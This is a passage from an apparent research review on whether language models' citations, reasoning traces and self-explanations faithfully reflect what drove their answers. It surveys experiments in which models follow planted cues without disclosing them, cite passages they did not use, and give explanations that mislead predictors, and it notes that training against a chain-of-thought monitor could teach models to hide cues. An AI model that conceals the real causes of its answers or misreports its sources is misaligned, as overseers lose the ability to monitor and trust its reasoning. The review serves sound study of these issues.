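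But 57% is the highest of three results for one model on one collection of questions. It covers only passages the model had already judged relevant, and only answers in which the copied phrase reappeared. On the same collection, Khan and Bhuyan got 14.0% with a different model, prompt, search method and rule for choosing the words, and nobody has worked out which of these differences matters. Their results vary fivefold between collections.

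A more basic problem is that both experiments measure how often a citation moves after someone tampers with a passage, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan's summary that "roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful" treats the first measure as if it were the second.

### What planting cannot show

In the Heath Ledger case, the model may have taken the answer from the article about him both times and attached the second citation to the wrong passage, or it may have produced the answer from its training and used neither passage. The test cannot distinguish these possibilities because it leaves the original source in place. It does show how the model assigns citations, which in this case was to the passage containing the planted words.

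A citation can also stay in place even if the model didn't use the source. A model could answer from memory, search carefully for a passage that really supports the answer, and pass the planting test every time. The share of citations that move could therefore be higher or lower than the share that are unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan also object that citing the cartoon summary could count as following instructions, because the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the summary did contain part of the answer once the words were added. They did not check by hand how many cases fit this explanation. Wallat and colleagues also note that their test assumes the inserted text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, which only an examination of the model's internals could confirm. *How Do LLMs Cite?* examines those internals by tracing the circuit that determines whether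 the model cites.

### Removing the source

A more direct test is to remove the cited passage. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) use the term "context attribution" for finding the parts of the context that led a model to write a statement. Unlike a search for supporting text, context attribution should also find a page that the model misread.

Their measure compares how probable the model's original answer is with and without a passage d:

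```
log P(answer | question, all passages)
    − log P(answer | question, all passages except d)
```

Suppose a model gives its answer with probability 0.90 when it has the passage and 0.30 when it doesn't. The score is log(0.90/0.30), or about 1.1. Suppose instead that the answer is "Berlin" and removing the passage lowers its probability only from 0.98 to 0.97. The score is then about 0.01. Guo uses the plain difference between the two probabilities, here 0.60 and 0.01. In Guo's tests, this score identified sources with 87.2% precision, compared with 70.4% for a method based on the model's gradients, which estimate how sensitive the output is to each part of the input.

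Removing sentences one at a time is slow when the context is long. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead delete random sets of sentences, record how the answer's probability changes, and fit a simple model that gives each sentence a weight. In one example, 32 of these deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The method assumes the effects of different sentences roughly add up.

That assumption often fails when an answer draws on several passages. Jain and Vedam looked at 51 questions for which the system had retrieved at least two supporting passages. In 13.7% of them, the answer stayed correct when either passage alone was removed but became wrong when both were, a case of the overdetermination described earlier.

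They also removed single passages, where possible one that the model said it had used and that was actually relevant to the question. The share of correct answers fell from 58.5% to 28.5% for Qwen-3 8B and from 69% to 48% for GPT-5.2. Adding a second copy of the passage instead made little difference. So the passages mattered on average. But GPT-5.2 still answered almost half of the questions correctly without the chosen passage, and the experiment doesn't show whether it got those answers from the remaining passages or from memory. They also tested Qwen with no passages at all, and it answered 22% correctly.

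Experiments that remove a source need their own control, because any deletion shortens and rearranges the prompt. In *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?*, Vohra, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed the passage that contained the answer and, separately, a passage of similar length that did not. Removing the relevant passage lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 77.6 percentage points, while removing the other did not lower it. The size of the drop is not typical, because they had picked 64 cases in which earlier runs had succeeded with the passage and failed without it. But the comparison does show that the drop came from the missing content rather than the deletion itself.

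### Altering the source

When a model already knows an answer that a page states, removing the page may not change its response, even if the model would have followed the page had the two disagreed. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) make the passages disagree with the model's memory. They find a value, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it with a false value in every passage, and ask the question again. They count the answer as coming from the passages if the model reports the false value, and from memory if it repeats the original.

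They ran this test on five sizes of Qwen2.5 and on Llama-3.1-8B. The share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion parameters). For Llama, it was 15.7%. In the four largest models, 89–100% of the answers from memory still had a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages.

These rates depend heavily on the edit. The largest Qwen model kept its own value in 8.5% of cases when the false year was 2 to 5 years off, and in 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years off. In some of the latter cases, the model might have used the page's value if the edit had not made it absurd. In 140 cases, about a quarter of the total, the same model reported the false value but also objected to it. Abbas and colleagues count these as answers from the passages, and leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20%.

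In an early version of the experiment, the software changed the text of each passage but not its title. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029 in its text, and a model that read 2016 from the heading would seem to be answering from memory. Correcting this error roughly halved the rates.

The test changes all the passages at once, so it can distinguish answers based on memory from answers based on the retrieved passages as a group. It can't detect when a model uses one passage but cites another, an error that planting can expose. A low rate on one test therefore doesn't imply a low rate on the other.

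Abbas and colleagues also looked for a less demanding way to detect answers from memory. They gave each method pairs of answers, one from memory and one from the passages, and measured how often it ranked them correctly. Guessing would score 50%. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim scored between 45% and 55%. They argue that such checks are bound to fail because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is true of ordinary citations, but the edited passages in this experiment contradicted the answers from memory, so a good support checker should have caught them. The low scores are partly due to these checkers being poor at detecting a changed number.

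Scores based on removing one passage did a little better, at 54–67%, and ContextCite scored 51% on the one model they tried. The best methods compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages, and averaged 79%, but this mostly measures whether the model already knew the answer. A model can know an answer without using it. One Qwen model could produce the value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the edited passages for 191 of those. The method was also not accurate enough for its warnings to be worth showing to users. Altering the source and rerunning the model is still the better test, and it could also be run on commercial systems because it needs only the model's text output.

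### Training models to report what they used

Removing sources can also provide the training signal that the search agents lacked. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to end its answer by naming any supplied information it relied on. They then rerun the question four times without that information. They count the information as influential if the model gives the same answer at most once, and as not influential if it gives the same answer three or four times.

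Eleven leading commercial and open models did poorly at reporting whether a user's suggested answer had influenced them. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions, was between 50% and 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Nine of them acknowledged at most 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

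Zhou and colleagues then trained smaller models on their own answers, correcting only the final statement to match the result of the reruns. Balanced accuracy for Qwen3-8B rose from 49% to 86% on user suggestions. On long passages written to argue for a wrong answer, it rose from 66% to 77–84%, mainly because the model stopped crediting passages it hadn't needed. Because the corrections depend on removal, they treat a passage that confirms what the model would have answered anyway as having no influence, even if the model relied on it.

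### Selecting evidence before writing

Another approach is to choose the evidence first and write from it. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a model marks relevant spans of text in the documents, groups them into a plan with one group per sentence, and writes each sentence from its group. The marked spans become the citations, so there is no need to search for sources afterward.

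In long answers to questions, the cited text shrank from an average of 2,153 tokens (words or word fragments) per sentence to 65. An automatic check found support for 79% of sentences, compared with 50% for a model that cited as it wrote. In summaries of several documents, the share of supported sentences fell from 89% to 80%. The shorter citations also cut people's fact-checking time by more than half.

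These results concern support and convenience. Choosing the spans before the model writes the sentence makes it more likely that they shaped the sentence, but doesn't guarantee it. The documents stay in the prompt with the chosen spans highlighted, so the model can still take a fact from the text around them or from memory. The citation would be the same in each case, because the plan had already fixed it.

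*VeriTrace* (2026), a design for agents that write research reports, closes one of these routes. When the model writes a section, the software gives it no evidence except the quotations assigned to that section. A sentence therefore can't come from an unselected quotation, though it can still come from the model's memory or from the section plan, which already contains the points to make.

The selected evidence also has to reach the model that writes. Vohra and colleagues studied 1,463 cases in which a system had picked the right page and then had to fetch its text. Looking up the page by its identifier always retrieved the text. A keyword search of page texts for the page's title left the page out of the top five results in 26.6% of cases. If the system cited its selection in those cases, it would cite a page that the writing model never received.

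Forcing a model to attach evidence while it writes has problems too. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that on one set of biomedical questions with five documents each, models cited only the first two documents 81.8% of the time. The best documents may have come first, or the models may tend to cite whatever is at the top. Shuffling the documents would help distinguish these explanations. For a system that selects quotations before writing, the corresponding test is to change a fact in the selected quotation after the plan is fixed and see whether the sentence changes with it.

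## Experiments on reasoning traces: changing the prompt and editing the steps

Unlike a citation, which can only point to a document, a reasoning trace can mention anything that affected the answer, including a passing remark in the prompt. Researchers test traces by adding a cue to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether the trace mentions the cue when the answer changes. They also edit the trace and check whether the answer changes.

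A trace can pass either test and fail the other. In a fictional example, a shop raises a price of £100 by 10% and then cuts it by 10%, and two models have to work out the final price. The right answer is £99, because the cut is 10% of £110. The prompt includes a remark that a professor thinks the answer is £100. Both models answer £100, but would have answered £99 without the remark. The first model's trace reads "The rise adds £10 and the cut takes off £10, so the price is £100 again." The second model's reads "The professor thinks it is £100, so I will go with that." The experimenter then deletes each trace and makes the model answer immediately, with the remark still in the prompt.

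| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the professor | No | Yes |
| Answer with the trace deleted | £99 | £100 |
| Result of the cue test | Fails | Passes |
| Result of the editing test | Passes | Fails |

The model used the first trace to reach its answer, but the trace doesn't include why the model reasoned as it did. A developer who read it would conclude that the model is bad at percentages. The second trace had no effect on the answer, but the developer can still learn from it what went wrong.

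### Adding a cue

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the cue test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased prompts with cues unrelated to the question, such as worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position, or a suggested answer. On hard reasoning tasks, the models' answers shifted toward the option the cue favored, but their traces rarely mentioned the cue.

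Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length. It added six kinds of cue to multiple-choice exam questions, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern and metadata containing an answer, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that omitted the cue were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space is unlikely to be the main reason for the omissions.

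Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young infers that the models suppress what they recognize, though final answers are also much shorter than traces, which could also explain some of the gap. Either way, a user who sees only the answer usually won't learn of the cue.

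The most current models in these experiments are those of Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. They tested eleven, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on graduate-level science questions that each model could usually answer correctly. They put a wrong answer in metadata beside the question. Their measure has a control condition:

```
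silent following  =  share choosing the cued answer without acknowledging the cue
                     − share choosing the same answer when there is no cue
```

Silent following ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 to 38 for GPT-5.5 across the eleven models. The models that followed cues most often were not the ones that most often left them undisclosed. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, followed the most cues but disclosed them at an average rate. Anthropic returns only a summary of Claude's reasoning, so an acknowledgement in the full trace may be missing from the summary. The same could be true of GPT-5.5.

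### Cues that take work to follow

Dhoot and colleagues also tested the idea, from Emmons and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, that if a model can't follow a cue without writing out its working, the working should appear in the trace. One such cue gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which corresponds to option C.

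With cues like this, silent following fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of them, but almost always showed the calculation. The main exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points, which received a different version of the cue. This is good news for anyone who relies on traces to catch misbehaviour that requires hard thinking. But the experiment can't show whether the models were unable to follow the cue silently or were less willing to follow it once they had to work it out.

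How hard a cue is also depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues asked each model to solve the cues with and without a trace. For multiplying large numbers, the trace raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points but Opus 4.8's by at most 12, so developers have to measure this again for each new model. Even when models could have followed a cue without writing anything, they usually showed their working. The rate of silent following was at most 30% for every combination of model and type of cue. Like the second trace in the shop example, these traces disclose the cue although the model didn't need to write them. Models don't have to do this, and Dhoot and colleagues warn that training against a monitor could make them stop.

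### Cues that arrive through tools

An agent often learns what its user thinks from emails or notes that it retrieves. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The user's political leaning appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, with identical wording. Some versions stated the leaning in a plain summary, while in others the model had to infer it from raw emails or browsing history.

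A trace counted as disclosing the cue only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models disclosed the cue less often when it came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also disclosed it less often when they had to infer the preference.

Some of this gap may come from chance. Each topic had two sides, and the experimenters cued both equally often, so a model that ignored the cue and picked a side would match it half the time. The answers matched the cue in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues counted only cases where the same model had taken no firm position without the cue, which reduces the effect of standing opinions but doesn't rule out chance matches. If cues from tools had less influence, more of their matches would be due to chance, and in those cases there would have been no influence for the trace to report.

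### What counts as a mention

These experiments also need a way to decide whether a trace acknowledges the cue. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 traces, from cases where a model had switched to the cued answer. The first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second added a panel of three language models to judge traces without such a phrase. The third used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the cue had served as a reason for the answer. The table gives the share of traces that each method counted as acknowledging the cue.

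| Model | Phrase search | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by the second method and seventh by the third, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. The methods' results differ most for cues that give a user's or expert's opinion. For these, the second method accepted 883 traces that Claude rejected, while Claude accepted only two that the second method rejected. Many models apparently mention the opinion and then give other reasons for the answer. Whether that discloses the cue's influence is a matter of judgement, so a rate means little without the method used to measure it. Anthropic's 39% for DeepSeek-R1 came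 from a different prompt and a different version of the model.

The word "concealed" has the same problem. In a separate test of OLMo-3, Dhoot and colleagues found that 76% of the traces they had counted as concealing the cue still mentioned the planted metadata, so a careful reader would at least have known it was there. In these traces, the model often cited a success rate listed beside the planted answer instead of the answer itself.

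### Leaving out a cause and inventing one

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace that omits a cue may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any short text leaves out most of what happened inside a network. In their experiments on three small models, at least 80% of traces failed the cue test. When they replaced those traces with three dots, 60% of the answers changed for one model and one type of cue, so those answers had depended on the traces. As in the shop example, the two tests measure different things, so their results do not contradict each other.

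They also traced how an unmentioned cue reaches the answer. One measurement adds the cue to the prompt but keeps the trace that the model wrote without it. The other removes the cue from the prompt but keeps the trace that the model wrote with it:

```
direct effect    =  P(cued answer | cue, old trace)     − P(cued answer | no cue, old trace)
indirect effect  =  P(cued answer | no cue, new trace)  − P(cued answer | no cue, old trace)
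```

When the cue was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The new traces never mentioned the professor but still made the professor's answer more likely. In the shop example, this would mean pasting "the cut takes off £10" into a prompt without the professor and getting £100. So these traces contributed to the decision rather than only justifying it afterwards. But an overseer reading them wouldn't learn about the professor, which is what someone checking whether a model defers to authority needs to know.

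Another of their arguments is weaker. They generated many traces for each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the cue. With 16 traces, one model mentioned the professor's opinion at least once nearly 90% of the time. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and extra traces made little difference for the other two types of cue. They take the 90% result as a sign that single traces are merely incomplete. But an overseer normally gets one trace, and if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 independent attempts would still produce at least one mention about 89% of the time.

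Their automatic judge was also poor at recognizing mentions of the cue. Only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the cue did so, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. They repeated the editing tests using only traces that contained none of the cue's words and reached the same conclusions.

All of these cues are also artificial. A planted answer in a metadata tag is easy to insert and score, but a postcode that nobody thought to test might influence a real loan decision. A low rate of disclosure shows that a model can leave a cause out of its trace, but not how often this happens in everyday use.

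### Editing the trace

Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut reasoning traces short, paraphrased them, inserted mistakes into them and replaced them with filler. If the answer stays the same after these edits, the model probably didn't need the trace. They found that how much Claude models depended on the trace varied widely between tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) adds that larger models seemed to depend on it less.

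Later experiments show that the effect of editing a trace depends heavily on which part is edited. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3-4B on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. The model had answered all of them correctly, and it had access to the paragraphs throughout. Replacing the correct answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph made 51.1% of the answers wrong, while deleting a step made only 11.1% wrong. As a control, the experimenters paraphrased the trace without changing its content, which accounted for about 3 points of each figure. In 29.6% of the altered cases, the model gave the inserted title as its answer.

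So an answer can depend on a trace mainly because the model copies a conclusion from it. This makes any experiment that edits a whole trace harder to interpret, possibly including Zaman and Srivastava's measurement of the indirect effect, because a trace that argues for the professor's answer may also state that answer.

The timing of an edit matters as well. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) locates the point in a trace after which the model will give the same final answer even if the experimenter cuts off the rest. On competition mathematics problems, corrupting 20% of the numbers before this point left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs. Corrupting 20% of the numbers after it left the answer unchanged in 95%. The later part often contains passages in which the model appears to check or challenge its answer, and these had little or no effect on the outcome. (Measurements inside a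 model can sometimes detect the answer before the trace states it.)

### When an unchanged answer is misleading

A model may ignore a corrupted step, or notice and correct it. The answer is the same in both cases, although a model that corrects the step is clearly using its trace. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of edit to the traces of nine reasoning models, using only problems that all nine had solved, and let each model continue from the edited text. The models nearly always recovered the right answer, though less reliably after early edits.

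The models did respond to the damage, however. Random characters, irrelevant text and false steps could more than triple the length of the trace, as the models wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" and recovered. If the experimenters had recorded only the final answers, the traces would have looked unnecessary.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It kept the meaning but made traces shorter and answers less accurate, apparently because the new wording expressed less doubt. The paraphrases came from a different model and replaced the whole trace up to that point, not just one step. The loss of accuracy may come from giving the model text unlike its own, which is a risk in every editing experiment. The paraphrase control in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* is useful because it estimates the size of this effect.

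### Harder tasks

The best evidence that traces matter comes from tasks that a model finds difficult. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one step of a correct trace, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Forcing it to continue prevents it from starting again from the question in a fresh reply. The results for Gemma-2-9B, an older and fairly small model, were:

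| Tasks | Accuracy before editing | Wrong answers after a corrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The mathematics edits in this comparison changed numbers or operations, while the others changed statements in words, so the type of edit might explain the difference. Jia and Mu therefore tested the missing combinations. Edits in words produced wrong answers in only 6.5% of school mathematics cases, while edits to numbers did so in 64.5% of harder arithmetic cases, so difficulty mattered more than the type of edit.

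The figure for the hardest tasks probably overstates dependence, because a model is also more likely to make a fresh mistake on a hard problem, whatever the edit. Human annotators read a sample of continuations from these tasks that an initial rule had classified as following the corrupted step, and judged that 40% had ignored it. Training matters too, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained specifically to reason, carried fewer errors through to its answers than the study's other two models.

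Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, found similar dependence without corrupting any steps. They trained small models on school mathematics, some with rewards for correct answers and others with worked solutions. They then gave each model more and more of its own trace and measured the probability of its final answer. The probability rose as they supplied more of the trace, except in one group of Gemma models. Replacing the trace with one of similar length from another question lowered the probability by an average of 0.90 for one Qwen model but only 0.05 for one Gemma model.

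This counts against the idea that the models had settled on their answers at the start. But the last part of a mathematics trace usually contains the answer, and a trace from another question contains a different one, so copying the answer from the trace could explain part of both results. Repeating the experiments with the final answer removed from each trace would show how much the earlier steps contribute.

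Even when an answer depends on its reasoning trace, the trace may not be a sound argument. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained models on artificial mathematics problems whose steps a program can check. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. Models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems never wrote a valid trace, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems like those in their training. The paper adds that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model, and that validity and faithfulness are different properties.

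### Two measures that do not edit the trace's effect directly

Some recent measures use interventions to test something different. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare a model's internal activity when it answers directly with its activity when it answers after a trace. They use a sparse autoencoder to split the activity into thousands of features, each meant to represent one concept. They then take the features that appear in both cases, remove them from the computation of the direct answer, and measure how far that answer's probability falls.

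It falls a lot, while removing the same number of other features has almost no effect. But the amount of overlap barely predicts the size of the fall. Questions with above-average overlap had an above-average fall only 54% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. This is a reason to be wary of measures that only check whether two processes look alike.

The experiment does not show that the trace drove the answer. Wang and colleagues use only questions where the model gives the same answer with and without a trace, which excludes the cases where the trace changed the answer. They also measure activity at the point where the model gives its answer. Features that represent the answer would appear there with or without a trace, and removing them would lower the answer's probability even if the trace had been irrelevant.

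*FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) scores a trace by its coherence. The method keeps the first part of a trace and has a model write a faulty continuation. The model then judges whether the original continuation follows better from the first part. The score is the share of comparisons that the original wins, multiplied by the model's confidence that the trace leads to the correct answer. This helps select good solutions and find flawed steps. But a model that settled on £99 at once and then wrote a clean derivation would score well, while the trace that led the first model to £100 would score badly. *FACT-E* calls its measure "intra-chain faithfulness", which refers to whether the steps fit together, not to causal coupling.

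### Training models to disclose cues

Rewarding correct answers does not reliably make a model's reasoning trace show how it reached them. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, such training improved disclosure at first, but the gains soon levelled off. When the training rewarded models for exploiting a cue, they learned to use it, but their traces mentioned it less than 2% of the time, according to Young. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same pattern in arithmetic problems with a suggested answer that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong suggestions, while the rate at which its traces mentioned them stayed low and unstable. The traces became more faithful in this setting after several changes to the training procedure, including some that restrict which parts of the text the learning signal can reach.

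A model's disclosure of what influenced its answers can change during training. OLMo-3's developers published the model at each stage of training, and Dhoot and colleagues gave each version the same 100 exam questions with a planted answer as a cue. After training on example responses, the model followed the cue 19% of the time and did not disclose it in 43% of those cases. Often its reasoning reached the right answer, noted the conflict with the cue, and then switched to the planted answer, as in "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After the next stage, which trained it to prefer some responses over others, it followed the cue 15% of the time but did not disclose it in 57% of those cases, and it tended to argue for the planted answer. A final stage of reinforcement learning reduced following to 10% but did not significantly change the rate of nondisclosure. These results come from one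 family of models, and other training methods may have different effects.

Researchers have also trained models to mention cues, an approach called verbalization fine-tuning. Zaman and Srivastava doubt that it generalizes, because the cues in its tests closely resembled the ones in its training. The usual cue test is also flawed because it looks only at cases where the cue changed the answer, so a model that reported being influenced by every cue it saw would get a perfect score. The training method of Zhou and colleagues, described earlier, avoids rewarding such over-reporting because it also corrects a model for reporting that a suggestion influenced its answer when the suggestion made no difference.

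Asking for disclosure has mixed results. Gema and colleagues told their models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source. The gap in disclosure between cues from users and cues from tools narrowed in seven of the 15 models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became worse at disclosing cues from users.

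## Experiments on self-explanations: do they predict what the model does?

When a model explains its answer afterwards, editing the explanation can't change the answer, so the editing tests used on reasoning traces don't apply. Researchers instead test whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. Psychologists faced the same problem much earlier with people's accounts of their own choices.

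### How well people explain their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that position had mattered when the researchers asked. (Some may have denied it to avoid looking foolish, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge.)

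In another experiment, women read a long file on a job applicant and rated her on four qualities. The researchers had varied five details, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, so they could measure how much each detail changed the ratings. The readers then estimated these effects, as did observers who never saw the file and had only a one-line description of each detail. The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

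| Quality rated | Readers' estimates and real effects | Readers' estimates and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were right about intelligence, but the observers did just as well (0.98), presumably because everyone knows that excellent grades make a person seem clever. Both groups were wrong in similar ways about the other qualities. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their choices by judging which causes are plausible. They propose that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

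People will even explain choices they did not make. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other face before asking for their reasons. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 87% of the swaps went unnoticed at the time, and that some participants cited features that only the swapped face had, so those reasons can't have come from the original choice. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that comparisons of how certain, specific or emotional the reasons were found no significant difference between real and swapped choices. The wording therefore won't reveal which reasons people invented, though this doesn't prove that they also invent reasons for their real choices.

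The effect, called choice blindness, varies with the task. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) altered participants' ratings of faces by three points on a ten-point scale, and the participants missed about 41% of the changes.

More recent work has found introspection to be more accurate. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine attributes, then report how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between these reports and the weights inferred from a person's choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices and were paid for accuracy estimated the weights less accurately than the person did.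 So people can pass Nisbett and Wilson's test, at least when they describe a policy they have just applied 100 times. Describing such a policy is easier than finding the cause of a single choice, and about half of the people choosing homes had relied on just one attribute.

### Testing an explanation by prediction

The equivalent test for a language model is called counterfactual simulatability:

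1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The experimenter picks a similar question in which something has changed.
3. A predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and predicts how the model will answer the changed one.
4. The predictor makes the same prediction again, this time with the explanation.
5. The model answers the changed question, and the experimenter scores both predictions.

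The gain in accuracy from step 3 to step 4 measures how much the explanation helped the predictor. The bank's model, for example, refuses an applicant because of their postcode but cites their debts. If the changed question removes the debts but keeps the postcode, a predictor who believes the explanation will wrongly expect the model to approve the loan. An explanation that named the postcode would have led to the right prediction.

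The predictor is usually another language model, although *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also used human participants. Unlike the cue tests, the prediction test doesn't require the model to follow a planted suggestion, which newer models do less often.

### The case for self-explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that self-explanations carry some information. It tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Six datasets contain records of people, and the model has to judge, for example, whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The seventh consists of dilemmas about whom a car should hit. In the first six, each record was paired with another real record that differed in at most two features, which avoids describing people who couldn't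 exist. Five models, four of them among the 18, served as predictors.

A predictor that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

```
                     accuracy with explanation − accuracy without
normalized gain  =   --------------------------------------------
                               1 − accuracy without
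```

A score of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score means that they lowered accuracy. For Qwen 3 32B, explanations raised accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, which is about 10 of a possible 29 points, or roughly 36%. The table shows six of the 18 models.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
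| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Explanations from all 18 models improved predictions on average. Very small models gave less useful explanations, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. The subject mattered more than model size, with a normalized gain of 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the car dilemmas. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions much worse (−30.4%).

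In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when it could have swerved into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue into the women.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in about 5–15% of cases, depending on the model. The count has no control condition, and some of those predictors would have been wrong without the explanation too, so the explanation probably caused the errors in a smaller share of cases.

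Part of the gain may also have little to do with the model's reasons. Without explanations, the predictors expected too many answers to change. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 18%. A persuasive explanation could have this effect just by making the original answer look well-founded. The two strongest predictors made this mistake less often without explanations and gained only about 5 points from them, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

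### Explanations written by another model

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any plausible explanation would suffice by replacing each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers. Averaged by family, the normalized gain was 30–36% for a model's own explanations and 28–33% for the substitutes. A model's own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

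Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is consistent and counts against the view that self-explanations are empty. But it is small, since the outsiders' explanations provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit, and it may have a simpler source than introspection. The experimenters varied whether the model gave its explanation before or after its answer, so some explanations could have shaped the answers they explained. Most of the models could also draw on a reasoning trace, and the Gemma models, which could not, had the smallest advantage.

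### Where explanations do worse

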